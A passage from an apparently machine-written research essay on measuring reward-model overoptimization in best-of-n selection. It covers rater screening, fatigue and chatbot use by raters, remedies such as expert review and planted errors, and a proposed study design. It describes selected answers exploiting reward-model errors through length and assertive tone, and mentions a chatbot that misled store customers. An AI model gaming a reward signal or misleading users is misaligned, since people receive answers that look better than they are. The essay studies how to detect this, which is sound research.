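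If the versions tested are similar, counting them all as independent overstates the correction needed. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely their scores move together. On a different leaderboard, which uses fixed test questions, they find that 391 of 394 claims that one model beats the next-ranked model lacked statistical support before any correction. In a best-of-n study, different values of n often return the same answer, so the correction would be smaller too. The simplest solution is to choose n on one set of prompts and report results on another.

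### Screening, fatigue and raters who use chatbots

Screening raters for agreement with researchers removes careless people and any habit the researchers don't share. It can't remove a mistake the researchers also make, and it may favour raters who make it. Short screening tests are also unreliable. In GopherCite's first round, 24 of 100 people reached 85% agreement on 20 comparisons. If all 100 had agreed with the researchers 75% of the time in the long run, about 23 would still have passed by luck. After screening, researchers should therefore measure the remaining raters' agreement on new questions, preferably including answers selected at large n.

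Time limits can create a bias that grows with n. In AlpacaFarm, answers selected by a reward model trained on human choices were more than twice as long at n = 128 as at n = 1. A rater with a fixed time per answer would have less than half as much time to check each sentence at n = 128. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the workers' conditions.

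Fatigue may have a similar effect. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that strain could change what raters prefer, and that raters who work under the same conditions would drift in the same direction. Agreement checks wouldn't reveal this shared drift. They propose ways to test the idea but report no measurements, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content. Mixing all values of n within each shift would at least stop fatigue from affecting one n more than another. Repeating some pairs early and late in a shift would show whether verdicts change.

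Some raters don't do the judging themselves. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that companies that supply contractors to OpenAI have dismissed several for using chatbots in their work. The article, published by 404 Media on September 22, draws on internal documents and interviews with anonymous contractors. One document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not to use AI detection tools, because they are unreliable. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, which suggests that chatbot use is common but isn't a measured rate. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

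Random verdicts are the least harmful of these, since they only pull every win rate towards 50%. If 10% of verdicts are random, distinguishing a 68% win rate from a 65% one takes about 4,900 comparisons at each n. If 10% of raters always pick the answer they think is worse, it takes about 6,300.

Chatbot use is worse because it adds to the shared bias. Raters who paste their pairs into the same chatbot all submit its preferences, so averaging over more of them won't remove that bias. Agreement checks may not catch these raters either, because AlpacaFarm's simulated raters matched the crowdworkers' majority vote about as often as another crowdworker did. A better check would use pairs that chatbots are known to misjudge and attentive people judge correctly.

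### Comparing the remedies

Delayed judgment has the clearest experimental support, since the online store's customers turned against the misleading chatbot once they learned what they had bought. But few tasks have such a prompt and clear outcome. A story has none, and the consequences of career advice may take years to appear.

Having experts check a subsample of the answers works for more tasks. In the study of confident wording, researchers caught many factual errors that crowdworkers had missed. Those researchers knew what they expected to find, so a new study should hide from its experts how each answer was selected.

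Experts can't read everything, but ordinary verdicts can make their reviews go slightly further. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human reviews a study needs when a language model judges the remaining answers. The same approach works with experts in place of the human reviewers and crowdworkers in place of the language model. If $m$ of $N$ answers get an expert review, and $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the two kinds of verdict, the reviews are worth about

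$$\left(\frac{1-R^2}{m} + \frac{R^2}{N}\right)^{-1}$$

reviews without such help. An agreement rate of 77% on balanced pairs gives a correlation of 0.54 and an $R^2$ of 0.29. With 4,000 crowdworker verdicts, 400 expert reviews are then worth about 540. The gain is modest, and the experts must review winners at every n of interest, because a correction measured on ordinary answers won't hold for selected ones.

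Researchers can measure how often raters catch errors by planting some in the answers. Dividing the rate at which raters report errors by this detection rate gives an estimate of the true error rate. The detection rate can change with n, because selection may favour an assertive tone, and crowdworkers in the wording study seem to have missed a larger share of the errors in assertive answers. Researchers therefore need to plant errors in the selected answers at each n, in the same tone as the surrounding text. Real errors in those answers may still be harder to spot than planted ones, so the measured detection rate is probably too high.

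Kim's team asked raters about each criterion separately, which revealed that image quality fell as prompt-matching improved. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a similar approach for text, with separate scores for quality and unnecessary wordiness at n = 16, 64 and 256. Cox reports that OpenAI's contractors also check ChatGPT's replies specifically for sycophancy. But separate questions don't guarantee independent answers, because a rater's overall impression can affect every score, as seems to have happened in the wording study.

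So far, new panels of raters have also liked the selected answers of WebGPT and GopherCite, so the gains are unlikely to have come mainly from the original raters' habits. New panels are much less useful for detecting mistakes that most people make.

AI-written critiques have the weakest support in this literature. The WebGPT and GopherCite papers propose having a model search for evidence against an answer, but neither tests it. A critic could help raters with facts they have no time to check. It could also make the same mistakes as the reward model or lead raters to change correct verdicts, so a study should measure both the planted errors it helps raters catch and the false alarms it causes.

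### A design for measuring agreement against n

One suitable task would be explaining common medical conditions, because people judge the answers partly by taste but specialists can check them for errors. The researchers would collect 4,000 prompts for the main test and 1,000 more for choosing instructions and settings. For each of the 4,000, they would generate a single set of 1,024 answers and select the one the reward model scores highest among the first 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. The reward model would score about four million answers in total.

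Raters would then compare the winner at each n with the winner at 4n, without knowing which is which. On a quarter of prompts the two winners are the same answer, because the best of 4n answers has a one-in-four chance of being among the first n. This leaves about 3,000 comparisons per step and 15,000 in all. The comparisons at each step could detect a preference of 52.6% or more for either winner, equivalent to a change of roughly 2 points in the win rate against the base model. At ten minutes each, as for WebGPT, the 15,000 comparisons would take 2,500 hours.

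Half the raters would come from the pool whose choices trained the reward model, and half would be new. Before choosing, every rater would mark factual errors and separately rate clarity. The researchers would plant an error in one comparison in 20, or about 150 per step, and leave those comparisons out of the preference results.

Specialists who don't know n would check the winning answers at n = 1, 16 and 1,024 on 400 of the prompts. Those 1,200 reviews would be enough to detect a rise from 12% to 20% in the share of answers with errors. Other reviewers would count the answers containing dangerous advice among all 4,000 winners at n = 1,024, and the researchers would report that count separately from any average.

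If approval falls among both groups of raters while the reward model's score keeps rising, the reward model's own errors are the likely cause. If approval falls only among the new raters, the reward model has probably learned a preference particular to the original raters. If both groups keep preferring the winners as n grows while the specialists find more errors in them, the study has found overoptimization that the raters did not detect.

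As a last step, the researchers would show some raters the specialists' notes and ask them to choose again, which would help to show whether the raters had missed something or have different preferences. Raters who change their minds had missed something. If others accept that the notes are correct but still prefer the same answer, they are weighing accuracy against other qualities differently from the specialists, and the researchers have to decide whose priorities the reward model should follow.
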